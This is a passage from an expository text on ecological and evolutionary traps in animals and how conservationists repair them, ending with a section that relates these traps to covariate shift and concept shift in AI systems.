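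A trap can also become more dangerous as the population shrinks. Suppose birds still prefer a wood that has deteriorated. It has 100 territories, and each bird there leaves 0.8 descendants on average. A second wood has 200 territories, where each bird leaves 1.3. If there are 300 birds, 100 settle in the first wood and 200 have to use the second. Together they leave 80 + 260 = 340 descendants, so the population could grow. If a hard winter leaves 100 birds, they all settle in the first wood and leave 80 descendants. Below about 167 birds, this population shrinks, and as it does, fewer birds use the better wood.

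An Allee effect occurs when individuals do worse because their population is small. Kokko and Sutherland (2001), in *Ecological traps in changing environments*, showed that a trap can cause one. They simulated populations of about 1,000 animals whose preferred habitat suddenly became worse, with a 3% chance each year of a catastrophe that halved survival. When the habitat's quality fell by 35% and the animals kept their old preference, more than half of the populations died out within 200 years. When it fell by 40%, about 90% died out.

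Kokko and Sutherland then ran the same simulations with animals that immediately adjusted their preferences to the new conditions. None of those populations died out. The second habitat had never deteriorated and could have supported more than half of the original population, but animals with the old preference left it empty when their numbers were low.

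## Escape by learning or evolution, and how adaptation can create a trap

The simulated animals in Kokko and Sutherland's model avoided extinction by changing their preferences immediately. Real animals change more slowly, as individuals learn from experience or populations evolve over generations. Both processes often fail to free animals from a trap and can lead them into a new one.

### Four steps in learning

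*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* divides learning into four steps: an animal perceives a cue, responds to it, experiences the outcome and adjusts its behaviour. If any step fails, the animal may keep making the same mistake, even if it learns well in other situations.

Perception fails when an animal cannot detect a cue or pays no attention to it. Fathead minnows can learn to recognize a new predator, but not in cloudy water, where they don't see it well enough. Some animals time their breeding by day length and ignore a warm winter, because winter temperatures did not predict spring conditions in the past.

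An animal that stays away from something learns nothing about it. Wrongly avoiding something good is therefore harder to correct than wrongly approaching something bad, provided the animal survives the experience.

Whether an animal benefits from trying something new depends on how long it can use what it learns. Suppose a familiar food yields 5 units of energy a day. A new food has a 30% chance of yielding 9 units a day and a 70% chance of yielding 1. Its average yield is only 3.4, so an animal that had to pick one food permanently should keep to the familiar one. But an animal that can try the new food for a day and go back if the yield is low gets 617 units on average over 100 days, compared with 500 if it never tries the new food. With only two days left to live, it would average 9.6 units by trying the new food and get 10 by not trying it, so it should keep to the familiar one. The same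 is true if the yields change so often that the animal has no time to benefit from a discovery.

Even an animal that responds may never experience the outcome in a way it can learn from. An animal cannot learn from a fatal mistake, so people who train animals to avoid toxic prey have to arrange a first encounter that does not kill them. Some animals make a choice, such as where to spawn, only once in their lives. Others leave before the outcome occurs. A frog that leaves after laying her eggs in a pond will not see whether the pond dries up before her tadpoles have grown, so she cannot learn to choose a deeper one next time. An outcome can also come too soon after the cue, as when a train reaches an animal before it can react.

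Finally, an animal may experience a bad outcome and still not adjust. If a food has always been unreliable, a series of bad meals looks like ordinary bad luck, and the animal keeps coming back. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement effect. Other changes require an animal to reverse what it has learned, as when farmers start spraying a crop that used to be safe to eat. Species from honeybees to primates can do this, but switching to a different kind of cue is harder. Young salmon learn the smell of their home stream and later follow it back to breed. If pollution interferes with their sense of smell, they are unlikely to switch to navigating by sight.

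The parcel robot, whose policy is fixed, cannot take this last step at all.

### When experience misleads

Learning can also create a trap even when it works as it should. Gannets and other seabirds have learned to follow fishing boats for the unwanted fish that crews throw overboard. Each easy meal makes a bird more likely to follow the next boat. But the discarded fish is poorer food than the birds would otherwise catch, and it is unsuitable for their chicks. To escape, a gannet would have to learn to avoid boats even though following them brings an immediate meal every time and the harm comes later, to its chick.

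Red-necked grebes, which are diving waterbirds, face a different problem. In eastern Poland they nest on carp ponds, which farmers stock with either newly hatched or year-old fish. In spring, some of the year-old fish are the right size for adult grebes to eat. By the time the chicks hatch, these fish are too big for the chicks to swallow and have reduced the supply of insects and amphibians. Ponds with newly hatched fish offer little food in spring but plenty for the chicks later. The grebes show little or no preference between the two kinds of pond, so the ponds with year-old fish are an equal-preference trap.

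Grebes live long enough to learn from a bad year. Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive*, recorded 93 decisions by marked birds about where to nest the following year. Birds on good ponds moved in 12 of 53 cases, while birds on poor ponds moved in 33 of 40, and 25 of those 33 moves were to ponds that had been good the year before. Kloskowski also saw 16 birds from poor ponds visit other ponds late in the season, and 13 of them nested the next year on a pond they had visited.

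But farmers often changed the fish between years. Of the 33 moves away from poor ponds, 26 ended on a pond that was poor in the new season. Good and poor ponds were about equally common, so a grebe that moved at random would probably have done better. Of the 40 poor ponds, 21 had become good, but only three of these still had their old residents. Birds on good ponds did better mainly because farmers often stocked those ponds the same way again. In the seven cases where a good pond turned poor, the residents came back anyway and raised no young.

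The sample is small, and some grebes may have moved out of the study area, but the birds seem to have judged correctly which ponds were good and then assumed that those ponds would stay good. That assumption is reasonable on natural lakes, where the food supply varies less from year to year. On the fish farms, last year's result was itself a cue that no longer predicted the outcome. A grebe could do better by learning that certain fish in spring mean hungry chicks in summer, but it would have to reject a pond full of food.

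### Evolution as a race

When individuals cannot learn to avoid the trap, a population may still escape if some of its members inherit better preferences or can cope with the bad option. These members leave more young than the rest, and their traits spread. Evolutionary rescue happens when this process saves a declining population before its numbers fall too low. The population shrinks and then recovers, so a graph of its size over time is U-shaped.

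A simplified model shows how deep the U can be. Suppose a population of N₀ animals is in a trap, and its growth rate starts at −d a year. Adaptation improves the growth rate by a constant amount k each year, so after t years the rate is −d + kt. Adding up the growth over time gives a population of

N(t) = N₀ exp(−dt + kt²/2).

The population stops shrinking when its growth rate reaches zero, which happens after d/k years. Putting that time into the formula gives the lowest population:

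N(lowest) = N₀ exp(−d²/(2k)).

The table applies this to a population of 10,000. If d is 0.5, the population would lose about 39% of its members each year without adaptation.

| Initial rate of decline (d) | Yearly improvement (k) | Years until the lowest point | Lowest population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | About 820 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | About 19 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 12.5 | About 2,100 |
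| 1.0 | 0.05 | 20 | Fewer than 1 |

The population has a fair chance of recovering if 820 animals are left, but if only 19 are left, a hard winter or a few unlucky breeding seasons could wipe it out, even though it is adapting throughout and would eventually have grown again.

The rate of decline matters especially because the formula squares it. If d doubles, adaptation has to be four times as fast to keep the lowest population the same. Starting with more animals helps less, because the lowest population only grows in proportion. With ten times as many animals at the start, the population in the second row would fall to about 190 instead of 19.

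Real populations are unlikely to improve at a constant rate. Natural selection can only spread heritable traits that some animals already have or that arise by mutation, and a shrinking population tends to lose such variation. If no animal inherits a better preference or way of coping, k is zero and the population declines until it dies out.

### Butterflies and garlic mustard

Several North American butterflies are now in a race to adapt to garlic mustard, which settlers brought from Europe in the nineteenth century and which has since spread through woods across much of the continent. Females lay eggs on it because its chemistry resembles that of their native host plants, but it contains substances that stop many caterpillars from feeding or growing properly.

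The butterflies can escape the trap if the adults evolve to avoid the harmful host or the young evolve to survive on it. *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance* describes the same two routes for parasitoids, insects whose young develop inside other insects.

In *Escaping an evolutionary trap*, Keeler and Chew (2008) compared mustard white butterflies (*Pieris oleracea*) from a site in Massachusetts, where they had lived alongside garlic mustard for perhaps 60 to 100 generations, with others from parts of Vermont that the plant had not reached. They let each female choose between garlic mustard and toothwort, a native host, and then divided her caterpillars between garlic mustard and normal food plants.

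Keeler and Chew had predicted that females with a long history of garlic mustard would avoid it, but the Massachusetts females laid about 74% of their eggs on it, compared with about 41% for the Vermont females. The Massachusetts caterpillars seemed to cope somewhat better with the plant. In the first generation of the season, 17% of them survived to pupate on garlic mustard, compared with 7% of those from Vermont, though this difference was only marginally significant. On normal plants, 81% of the Massachusetts caterpillars and 90% of the Vermont caterpillars survived. The survivors on garlic mustard took about nine days longer to pupate and weighed about a third less, so they would probably lay fewer eggs. In the second generation, only one caterpillar from either area survived on garlic mustard.

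These figures imply that the Massachusetts butterflies were still in a severe trap. If a female divided her eggs as these females did, about a third of her young would pupate, compared with about four-fifths if she laid only on normal plants. The young had become slightly better at surviving on garlic mustard, but the adults had also become more attracted to it. Keeler and Chew suggest that the preference may have evolved faster than the ability to digest the plant. Experience may also explain part of the preference, because Keeler and Chew caught most of the females in the wild, where those from Massachusetts could already have encountered garlic mustard.

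The mustard white may have needed a decline in parasitism to adapt even this far. It had also been losing caterpillars to a parasitic wasp that people had introduced to control a different butterfly. Later, a second introduced wasp, which mainly attacks that other butterfly, began to displace the first. Morton, Thorn and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling the decline and potential recovery of a native butterfly*, simulated several ways a population could have adapted to garlic mustard. In the most likely one, some butterflies already carried a trait that had made no difference until garlic mustard arrived, and the decline in parasitism gave the trait time to spread. In the rescue formula, fewer deaths from wasps would have made d smaller.

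Herlihy, Van Driesche and Wagner (2013), in *Why has a population of the Massachusetts state-listed butterfly Pieris oleracea prospered*, investigated a mustard white population that was thriving on an invasive form of cuckoo flower rather than on garlic mustard. A population's survival near garlic mustard therefore does not by itself show that it has adapted to the plant.

A close relative, the West Virginia white, shows no sign of escaping. Its caterpillars cannot complete their development on garlic mustard. *Biogeography and phenology of oviposition preference and larval performance of Pieris virginiensis* (Augustine and Kingsolver, 2017) compared butterflies from West Virginia, which may have lived with the plant for up to 84 generations, with butterflies from parts of North Carolina without it. Early in the season, the West Virginia females laid 68% of their eggs on garlic mustard and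 the North Carolina females laid 71%. Caterpillars from both states survived equally badly on it.

The trap also worsened as the season went on. Late in the spring, females in West Virginia laid nearly all their eggs on garlic mustard, probably because toothwort had begun to wither while garlic mustard stayed green. Only 37% of the late females laid any eggs in the tests, compared with 75% of the early ones. But Augustine noticed that the butterflies were more numerous at the West Virginia sites than at the North Carolina sites, so the trap had not yet made them scarce in West Virginia.

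Garlic mustard is also a trap for a third native butterfly, the falcate orangetip, according to *The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap*. One plant can therefore trap several related species, and if one of them partly escapes, the others may not.

### When the animal changes and its preference does not

In all these cases, the surroundings changed and the animals failed to keep up. A trap can also form because the animals change. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, saw this happen by accident while trying to breed spider mites, tiny plant pests, with new preferences.

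In each generation, Mortier and Bonte put 100 female mites from each of 12 populations at the point where a tomato leaf met a cucumber leaf, and checked a day later where the mites had gone. In four populations, they bred only from the mites that had chosen tomato. In another four, they bred only from those that had chosen cucumber, and in the last four they alternated between the two. This is about as strong as selection can be, since no mite that made the wrong choice had any young. After ten generations, the preferences had not changed, and the mites still tended to choose cucumber. Mortier and Bonte think that the mites had too little inherited variation in preference for selection to change it.

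The mites' performance on each plant had changed. Between tests, the researchers kept every population on tomato. At the start, females produced about as many young on cucumber as on tomato, so a preference for cucumber did no harm. By the end, although neither plant had changed, they did worse on cucumber than on tomato, and the same preference had become a mistake.

Mortier and Bonte tested only a few females at the start, and they attribute the decline on cucumber partly to chance genetic changes in small populations. They also found that mites raised on tomato were more likely to choose tomato than mites raised on cucumber were. The few that settle on tomato, the better plant, may therefore have young that tend to choose it too, which would gradually weaken the trap.

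### The checkerspots of Schneider's Meadow

Adaptation had far worse consequences for a population of Edith's checkerspot, a butterfly of western North America. The population lived around a wet meadow on a cattle ranch in Carson City, Nevada. It came to depend on a plant that ranching had brought there, and died out when the ranching stopped (Singer and Parmesan, 2018, *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource*).

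The butterflies had traditionally laid their eggs on *Collinsia parviflora*, a small native plant that withers by early summer. A caterpillar that feeds longer in spring becomes a female that can lay more eggs, but she lays them later, and her young may starve when the plants wither. The butterflies had evolved to lay many eggs late, and many of their young starved.

Cattle ranchers had introduced ribwort plantain, a European weed that stays green throughout the caterpillars' feeding season. Caterpillars grew about 18% more slowly on plantain but were much more likely to survive. In 1982, 24% of the young on plantain survived from egg to the second caterpillar stage, compared with 4% of those on *Collinsia*. So plantain, unlike garlic mustard, was the better choice from the beginning.

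The population also had the variation it needed to evolve quickly. In similar populations that had never encountered plantain, no female preferred it, but about 20% accepted both plants equally. At Schneider's Meadow, about 7% of the females tested preferred plantain in 1982, about 50% by 1990, and 100% in 2005. To check whether this change was genetic, the researchers caught butterflies in 1983 and 1990 and raised their offspring on *Collinsia* in the laboratory. The offspring of the 1990 butterflies still preferred plantain more strongly.

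Singer, Parmesan and a colleague warned in 1993 that insects which adapt to a human practice may come to depend on it, and that people can change their practices faster than insects can evolve.

In late 2005, after the owner died, the meadow was sold and the cattle left. Grass grew up around the plantain. The table shows how the two plants fared. A plant counts as overgrown if taller vegetation surrounded more than half of it.

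| Year | Plantain overgrown | *Collinsia* overgrown | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Under 10% | Under 5% | All females tested preferred plantain |
| 2007 | 96% | 11% | All females tested preferred plantain, and all caterpillars found were on it |
| 2008 | 19% | 14% | None found |
| 2009 | 12% | 12% | None found |
| 2014 | 9% | 18% | Nine groups of caterpillars, all on *Collinsia* |

Checkerspot eggs and caterpillars need warmth. Singer and Parmesan later found that the spots where the butterflies would lay their eggs were on average 13.4°C warmer than the surrounding air on exposed plantains, but only 6.0°C warmer on overgrown ones. The grass also made the plants harder for females and caterpillars to find.

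Nobody directly observed how the butterflies died. Singer and Parmesan blame the cooling partly because the same thing has happened to other butterflies that need warmth. Britain lost its large blue butterfly after disease killed the rabbits that had kept the grass short, and conservationists had to restore grazing before they could bring the butterfly back. The timing at Schneider's Meadow fits the cooling explanation well, but the explanation remains an inference from one population.

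Singer and Parmesan consider this a new kind of trap, because existing definitions describe a resource that harms animals when they first use it. Robertson and Hutto's criteria do not depend on how a preference arose, so the meadow in 2007 could qualify as a severe trap. Confirming this would require comparing survival on the two plants that year, but the researchers made their comparisons in the 1980s, when plantain was still the better plant.

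### How success removes a fallback

*Collinsia* was still growing at Schneider's Meadow when the butterflies died out, but the females were no longer inclined to lay their eggs on it. It was most common in the dry sagebrush around the edge, where removing the cattle had little effect. Singer and Parmesan conclude that the population would probably have survived if some females had still been laying eggs on it.

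They lost it because they did so well on plantain. In a hypothetical meadow with room for 1,000 butterflies, 800 inherit a preference for a new plant and 200 for the old one. Each year, before crowding reduces their numbers, every butterfly on the new plant leaves 1.3 descendants and every butterfly on the old plant leaves 0.9. After ten years, only about six of the 1,000 still prefer the old plant, and after 15 years only one does. If the new plant then fails for a single year, only that butterfly is left.

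The new plant would have been the better choice in each of those 15 years, so nothing would have warned the butterflies or stopped the old preference from declining. A preference that will be useful only later gives an animal no advantage now. The real population followed a similar course. In 2002, the researchers found three groups of caterpillars on *Collinsia* and an estimated 1,576 on plantain. By 2007 they found none on *Collinsia*, and two years after the cattle left, the population was gone.

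Plantain was overgrown only briefly. By 2008 most of it was back in full sun, and either plant could have supported the butterflies again. A fallback that carried even a few of them through one or two bad years might have been enough. The warehouse could also be left without a fallback if the robot worked flawlessly for years and the company sold its trolleys because they seemed to waste space. It would then have no trolleys to use when the robot had to be switched off.

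Adopting plantain may once have saved the butterflies. In January 1988, temperatures nearby fell to −25°C without the usual snow to insulate the ground, and the population almost disappeared. The survivors were confined to a small, sheltered slope that had plantain but no *Collinsia*. Singer and Parmesan suggest that a population that used only *Collinsia* might have died out then, though they caution that the adults seen on the slope may have grown up on *Collinsia* elsewhere and come for nectar. If plantain did save the population in 1988, only a population that used both plants would have been safe both then and 20 years later, when plantain doomed it.

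Butterflies did return to the meadow. *A poison'd chalice tale*, Singer's own account of the research, describes how he went there in 2014 to confirm the extinction and was horrified to find caterpillars. The nearest known population was almost 38 kilometres away, and the furthest the species had spread in ten years in an earlier study was 4.5 kilometres. A fire in 2012 had probably helped by making *Collinsia* grow larger and live longer at the distant site, which let the butterflies there multiply. The newcomers could use *Collinsia* because their ancestors had not adapted to plantain. The ability to fall back on *Collinsia* had therefore survived in a different population, and it returned to the meadow largely by luck.

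*Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host* (Singer and Parmesan, 2019) describes checkerspots at Rabbit Meadow in California that traditionally laid their eggs on a long-lived plant called *Pedicularis*. From about 1967, loggers cleared patches of forest, killing the *Pedicularis* there. The fires they set afterwards fertilized another species of *Collinsia* and made it live longer. Butterflies moved into the clearings, switched to *Collinsia* and flourished, but after about 20 years these populations died out. This time the loss was only partial, because butterflies much closer by, in the uncut forest between the clearings, had kept using *Pedicularis*.

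## Rescue by people: changing cues, outcomes and access

Butterflies returned to Schneider's Meadow largely by luck, but people can free animals from traps deliberately. Robertson and Blumstein describe four ways: make the trap less attractive, improve its outcome, block access to it, or make the alternatives more attractive. People can also try to teach the animals to choose differently.

These remedies can have different effects on the same trap. In the sprayed wood with the glistening leaves, switching to an insecticide that left no shine would only turn the severe trap into an equal-preference trap. If the foresters stopped spraying, the insects could return and the trap would disappear.

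### Making the trap less attractive

Solar panels attract aquatic insects, and asphalt attracts mayflies, because both surfaces reflect horizontally polarized light, as water does. Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*, tested how widespread this attraction is among flies that breed in water. They put trays of oil in five shades, from white to black, beside five rivers in New York State and caught 6,720 flies. All seven families they analysed tended to prefer the trays that polarized light more strongly. Natural water polarizes roughly 30% to 80% of the light it reflects, while solar panels can polarize more than 95%.

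White surfaces polarize light only weakly, so in 2010 Horváth and colleagues tried dividing dark surfaces with white lines. The table shows their results as reported in Enviweb's *Reducing the potential 'ecological trap' of solar panels*. Each number is how many times more insects they caught on the undivided surface than on the divided one. For horseflies, which they could not catch, the number compares touchdowns instead.

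| Insects | Shiny black surface, without and with white lines | Plain black panel and white-gridded panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mayflies | 16.7 | 6.6 |
| Caddis flies | 26.5 | Not given |
| Long-legged flies | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| Horseflies | Not given | 8.7 |

The grid reduced the panel's output by an estimated 1.8%. Later field tests found that lines one to five millimetres wide are enough, so the loss could be smaller. Fewer landings should mean fewer wasted eggs, but Horváth and colleagues measured attraction rather than breeding, so their experiment does not show how many more young insects would survive.

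The evidence is much weaker for the most famous repair of this kind. Male giant jewel beetles recognize females by their size, red-brown colour and bumpy surface. Short brown beer bottles with bumps around the base shared these features, and males mobbed discarded bottles while ignoring nearby females. According to Robertson and Blumstein, the manufacturer later removed the bumps and the males went back to mating with females. They cite a 1983 paper by Gwynne and Rentz for the attraction, but give no source for the redesign or the males' return to females.

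The story is plausible, since a smooth bottle lacks one of the cues. But it would still be large and brown, and the old bottles lying in the bush would still have their bumps. To confirm the recovery, someone would have to show that males ignore the new bottles and that more males now find mates.

Beach lighting has had far more attention from managers. Sea turtle hatchlings mistakenly crawl toward the lamps, while adult females avoid lit beaches where they could safely nest. The females' avoidance is a perceptual trap. Since the early 2000s, Florida's wildlife commission has promoted shaded, downward-pointing lamps that emit long-wavelength light, which turtles barely notice. Robertson and Blumstein report that more than 83 coastal municipalities have adopted its recommendations and that the local power company has refitted over 1,000 street lights. They also report that green turtle nest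 counts rose 100-fold, which they credit to "these and other conservation efforts".

It is hard to say how much the lamps contributed, because turtles also benefited from bans on hunting and from fishing nets with escape hatches. The nest counts come from a 2014 review, and a hatchling saved in the early 2000s would have been little more than ten years old by then. Green turtles can take decades to mature, so few of the hatchlings saved by the new lamps could have been nesting. Darker beaches might have attracted more adult females immediately, but some of those females could have moved from other beaches.

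A more direct test would compare how many hatchlings reach the sea before and after a beach changes its lamps. Shaded or recoloured lamps keep hatchlings from heading inland. But how well they work along a whole coast depends on local rules, which vary and have loopholes, and on property owners, who are not always willing to change their lights.

### Making the outcome better

Sometimes nobody can change the cue. After leaving their colonies, young African penguins travel to cold water rich in chlorophyll, a sign of the plankton that sardines and anchovies eat. *Metapopulation Tracking Juvenile Penguins Reveals an Ecosystem-wide Ecological Trap* (Sherley, Ludynia and colleagues, 2017) describes how overfishing and climate change have made fish scarce there. According to Climate Signals' summary, the researchers tracked young birds from eight sites and estimated that the trap had reduced breeding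 numbers by about half. Managers can't change the cues across a whole ocean current, so they have to improve the supply of fish.

South Africa tested one way to do this between 2008 and 2015 by alternately closing and reopening the sea within 20 kilometres of four penguin colonies to boats that catch schools of fish in large encircling nets. Sherley, Barham and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian inference reveals positive but subtle effects of experimental fishery closures*, compared the closed years with the open ones while allowing for changes in the overall amount of fish. They later found a coding error that had made their estimates look too precise, but the main effects remained in their 2021 correction. Closures raised chick survival from about 73% to 81% at Robben Island and from 74% to 81% at Dassen Island, and chicks on Robben Island were also in much better condition. However, the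 evidence was clear in only three of the six comparisons, and two of the colonies showed no clear benefit.

The closures had a small effect on the population. In the researchers' model, penguins at the two western colonies declined by 19.5% a year without closures. Including the benefits measured at Robben Island slowed the decline to 18.3% a year. Starting from about 3,360 breeding pairs in 2015, the model predicted 421 pairs by 2025 with closures and 385 without. Robertson and Blumstein describe this as raising the growth rate by as much as 1% a year, which readers could easily mistake for an increase in the number of penguins.

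The closures were also in the wrong place to repair the trap, because they covered the waters where parents feed while raising chicks. Young penguins enter the trap after they leave the colony and travel much farther. Protecting the colonies lets more chicks survive to make that journey but doesn't make the destination safer. It may still be worth doing, because it slows the decline and leaves more time for other measures.

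Fishing is only one reason fish can become scarce. In March 2025, South Africa reached an agreement to protect the penguins' food supply after conservation groups went to court. Eighteen months later, allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reported that penguins were losing weight and that sardines had died along thousands of kilometres of coast. Coetzee replied that the evidence did not show that the die-off had caused widespread starvation (*Response to sardine mortality must be grounded in science and evidence*, 2026). By early November sardine fishing was on hold, and Bega linked the sardine deaths to a virus (*Sardine fishing in South Africa on hold after mass mortality*, 2026). Fewer than 10,000 breeding pairs of penguins remain, although one colony grew from 698 pairs to 790 in a year, according to Xinhua's *Critically endangered African penguin numbers rise at South African breeding colony*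 (2026).

Restoring a good outcome is simpler when people know what spoiled it. In the Negev Desert, a restoration project planted trees where none had grown before. *Trojan Females and Judas Goats* (Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing, 2017) explains that predatory birds used the trees as perches to hunt a critically endangered lizard. The lizards had no particular liking for trees, but their habitat still looked suitable to them after the trees made it dangerous. Robertson and Blumstein's remedy is to remove the trees and plant no more.

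Restoration can also go wrong by improving the cue without improving the outcome. Salmon lay their eggs in gravel, so managers have improved the gravel below some dams to encourage spawning. If the dam then releases too little water in late summer, many of the young die. Robertson and Blumstein recommend guaranteeing enough water and improving the gravel only where managers can control the flow.

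### Blocking access

Some endangered beetles lay their eggs in timber that loggers have stacked in the forest, and the larvae later die at the sawmill. Milling can't be made safe for them, but loggers can store the timber where adult beetles are unlikely to find it. Robertson and Blumstein cite an estimate that this would raise the beetles' reproductive success by between 5.2% and 23.1%.

They also suggest putting nets over the carp ponds where red-necked grebes fail to raise chicks. Nets over every pond would keep the grebes out of the good ones too, so farmers would have to cover only those stocked with year-old fish and move the nets whenever they changed the stock. A barrier therefore requires people to tell good habitat from bad on the animal's behalf.

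Distance can also be a barrier. *Polarized light pollution of matte solar panels* (Száz, Mihályi and colleagues, 2016) suggests that the best protection for aquatic insects may be to build solar panels away from rivers and other waters. But a short distance may not be enough. In the New York experiment, black flies preferred the darker trays most strongly close to the river, whereas long-legged flies and biting midges preferred them more strongly at 50 metres than at five. Insects farther from the river may have had fewer real alternatives. The experiment did not test trays kilometres from water, where fewer insects might come.

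### Making the alternatives more attractive

Bridge lamps draw night-flying mayflies up from the river to the lit asphalt, where they lay their eggs. Switching off the lamps would remove the attraction but leave the road unlit for drivers.

*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* describes a test of another solution. Researchers shone a torch near a lit bridge and found that even a fairly weak beam attracted mayflies away from the brighter lamps. They proposed a row of small lamps above the river to hold the insects there. The torch differed from the bridge lamps in colour as well as brightness, so the test could not show exactly which lamps would work best. Robertson and Blumstein report that in a later trial, in 2017, lamps at the base of a bridge kept mayflies near the water, where they laid their eggs successfully.

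This remedy leaves both the trap and the insect's preference intact. The mayflies still fly toward light, but the nearest light is now over the river. Somebody has to keep the lamps working, because the road will be as attractive as before on any night they fail.

Farmers use the same method to protect crops. They surround maize with plants whose smell attracts stem-boring moths more strongly than maize does. The larvae grow poorly on these plants, so the farmers have deliberately built a trap.

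### Teaching the animal

Cane toads, which people brought to Australia in 1935, poison many of the native predators that try to eat them. Trainers can give predators a first encounter they will survive by feeding them a small toad, or a piece of one, that contains a nausea-inducing chemical. The predators then associate the taste with illness and leave toads alone.

Jolly and colleagues (2018) tested this in Kakadu National Park with northern quolls, which are small carnivorous marsupials. They released 22 quolls trained to avoid toads and seven untrained ones. Toads killed almost all the untrained quolls within three days, while the trained ones lived longer and some mated. But the quolls came from an island without large predators and the training covered only toads, and dingoes killed many of the trained quolls.

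A larger trial used baits, which can reach wild animals without anyone having to catch them. Ward-Fear and colleagues reported in 2024 that they left doctored toad carcasses for freshwater crocodiles in gorges in north-western Australia. The crocodiles learned to refuse toad but still ate chicken. When live toads arrived, many crocodiles died at a site without baits but not at nearby baited sites. With so few sites, some other local difference could have contributed. Offspring also don't inherit the training, so managers may have to repeat it for each generation.

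### Finding the right cue

Most of these remedies depend on knowing what the animal is responding to. Managers used such knowledge to remove more than 230,000 feral goats from three of the Galápagos Islands. Hunters killed about 99% of the goats, but the last ones were hard to find. The managers then released female goats wearing radio collars, and these females sought out the survivors and led the hunters to them. To attract wary males, the managers sterilized some of the females and gave them hormones that kept them in heat.

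Other cues may be less obvious than the company that attracts goats. Some insect-eating birds settle in thinned forest because loggers leave dead trees standing. The tallest dead trees attract males, while females prefer the smallest ones as hunting perches, so Robertson and Blumstein list removing both. A manager who watched only the males would miss the cue that attracts females.

People may also be unable to sense the cue. Penguins can smell dimethyl sulfide, which plankton gives off, and *Important marine areas for endangered African penguins* suggests this may lead them to their feeding grounds. But they may instead be following some other feature of the cold water. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* notes that biologists still do not know how much these insects rely on polarized light compared with other signs of water.

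Even when biologists know the main cue, a repair can fail because they have overlooked part of it. Manufacturers put anti-reflective coatings on solar panels to capture more light, and Száz and colleagues expected the reduced reflection to make panels less attractive to aquatic insects. They laid glass with a matte coating beside shiny glass, both over black card, and watched which the insects approached.

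The matte coating worked on a sunny horse farm, where horseflies landed on the shiny surface about five times as often as on the matte one over 11 days. Beside a shaded mountain creek, midges visited both surfaces equally, but the matte one attracted four times as many mayflies as the shiny one. The coating made the trap worse for these mayflies, although Robertson and Blumstein later described the coatings as a weaker version of the white grid.

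Száz and colleagues think the explanation is the angle at which the reflected light vibrates. In the shade, the matte surface polarized light less strongly than the shiny one, but the angle varied less from point to point. Ripples make the angle vary, so a more uniform reflection may look like calm water, which some mayflies prefer. To a person, though, the matte glass would have looked less like a pond than the shiny glass. Because the researchers tested horseflies in the sun and mayflies in the shade, they could not tell how much of the difference came from the insects and how much from the light. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* describes a newer textured coating that may avoid the matte glass's problem.

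## Kinds of environmental change that an AI system faces

A system with a fixed policy can fail because it meets unfamiliar situations, or because familiar situations now lead to different outcomes. Let x be what the system observes and y the outcome it needs to predict. Engineers describe the first case as a change in P(x), how often each observation occurs, and the second as a change in P(y|x), how likely each outcome is given that observation.

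In a covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector that has seen only sunny days. Rain makes the pictures it receives unfamiliar but doesn't change what counts as a car. The detector may never have learned how cars look in the rain.

In a concept shift, P(y|x) changes. For example, a patient may develop resistance to a drug, so the same dose has less effect. A system that learned the old effect perfectly would now recommend too low a dose.

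An environment is nonstationary if its rules or frequencies change over time. In symbols, P_t(x, y) differs from P_u(x, y) for some times t and u, where P_t(x, y) is how often observation x and outcome y occur together at time t. For example, a warehouse is nonstationary if its managers keep moving the packing bench. Moving the parcel robot to a new warehouse is a distribution shift even if neither warehouse ever changes.

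### One event, two descriptions

The same event can be a covariate shift to one observer and a concept shift to another. Suppose a system buys machine parts that carry a certain label. The label is the cue x, and y is whether the part works. A hidden factor z also matters, namely whether the part is genuine or an imitation. The chance that a labelled part works is then

P(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z|x),

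which averages over genuine parts and imitations according to how common each is. Genuine parts work 90% of the time and imitations never do. If 98% of labelled parts are genuine, a labelled part works with probability 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0, or about 0.88. If only 50% are genuine, the probability falls to 0.45.

An inspector who can tell the parts apart sees a covariate shift, because genuine parts work as often as before and only the mix of parts has changed. For the buying system, which receives only the labels, the same change is a concept shift, because a label no longer indicates the same chance that a part works. Birds faced the same kind of shift when foresters made barren woods look green, because greenness no longer indicated good habitat as reliably.

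Even a system that could detect imitations might not have learned to do so. Before the change, a system that expected every labelled part to work would have been right 88.2% of the time, and one that also rejected imitations 90.2%, so training would have rewarded learning this distinction only slightly. After the change, the first system is right 45% of the time and the second 95%.

If the imitations arrive in addition to the genuine parts, the buying system could detect the change because the number of labelled parts nearly doubles. If they replace genuine parts, that number stays the same. In that case P(y|x) changes but P(x) does not, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that nobody can detect such a change without information about outcomes.

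A hidden factor can also influence both the cue and the outcome. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that a change in such a factor can produce covariate shift and concept shift at once. Barboza and colleagues give disease severity as an example, because the sickest patients are most likely to receive treatment and least likely to recover.

Suppose mild cases recover 90% of the time with a drug and 80% without it, while severe cases recover 50% of the time with it and 30% without. Doctors give the drug to 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. If half of all cases are severe, 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 70% of untreated ones, so the drug looks harmful. If the share of severe cases falls to 10%, recovery among treated patients rises to 78%. A system that didn't know how severe the cases were might conclude that the drug had improved,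 although its effect on each group is the same as before.

The remedy depends on which description is right. If the drug's effect had really changed, the system would need to learn the new effect. Here it needs information about severity. Reddy and colleagues found that extra variables carrying information about a hidden factor can help a model in new settings, even if those variables do not themselves affect the outcome.

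### Change that never stops

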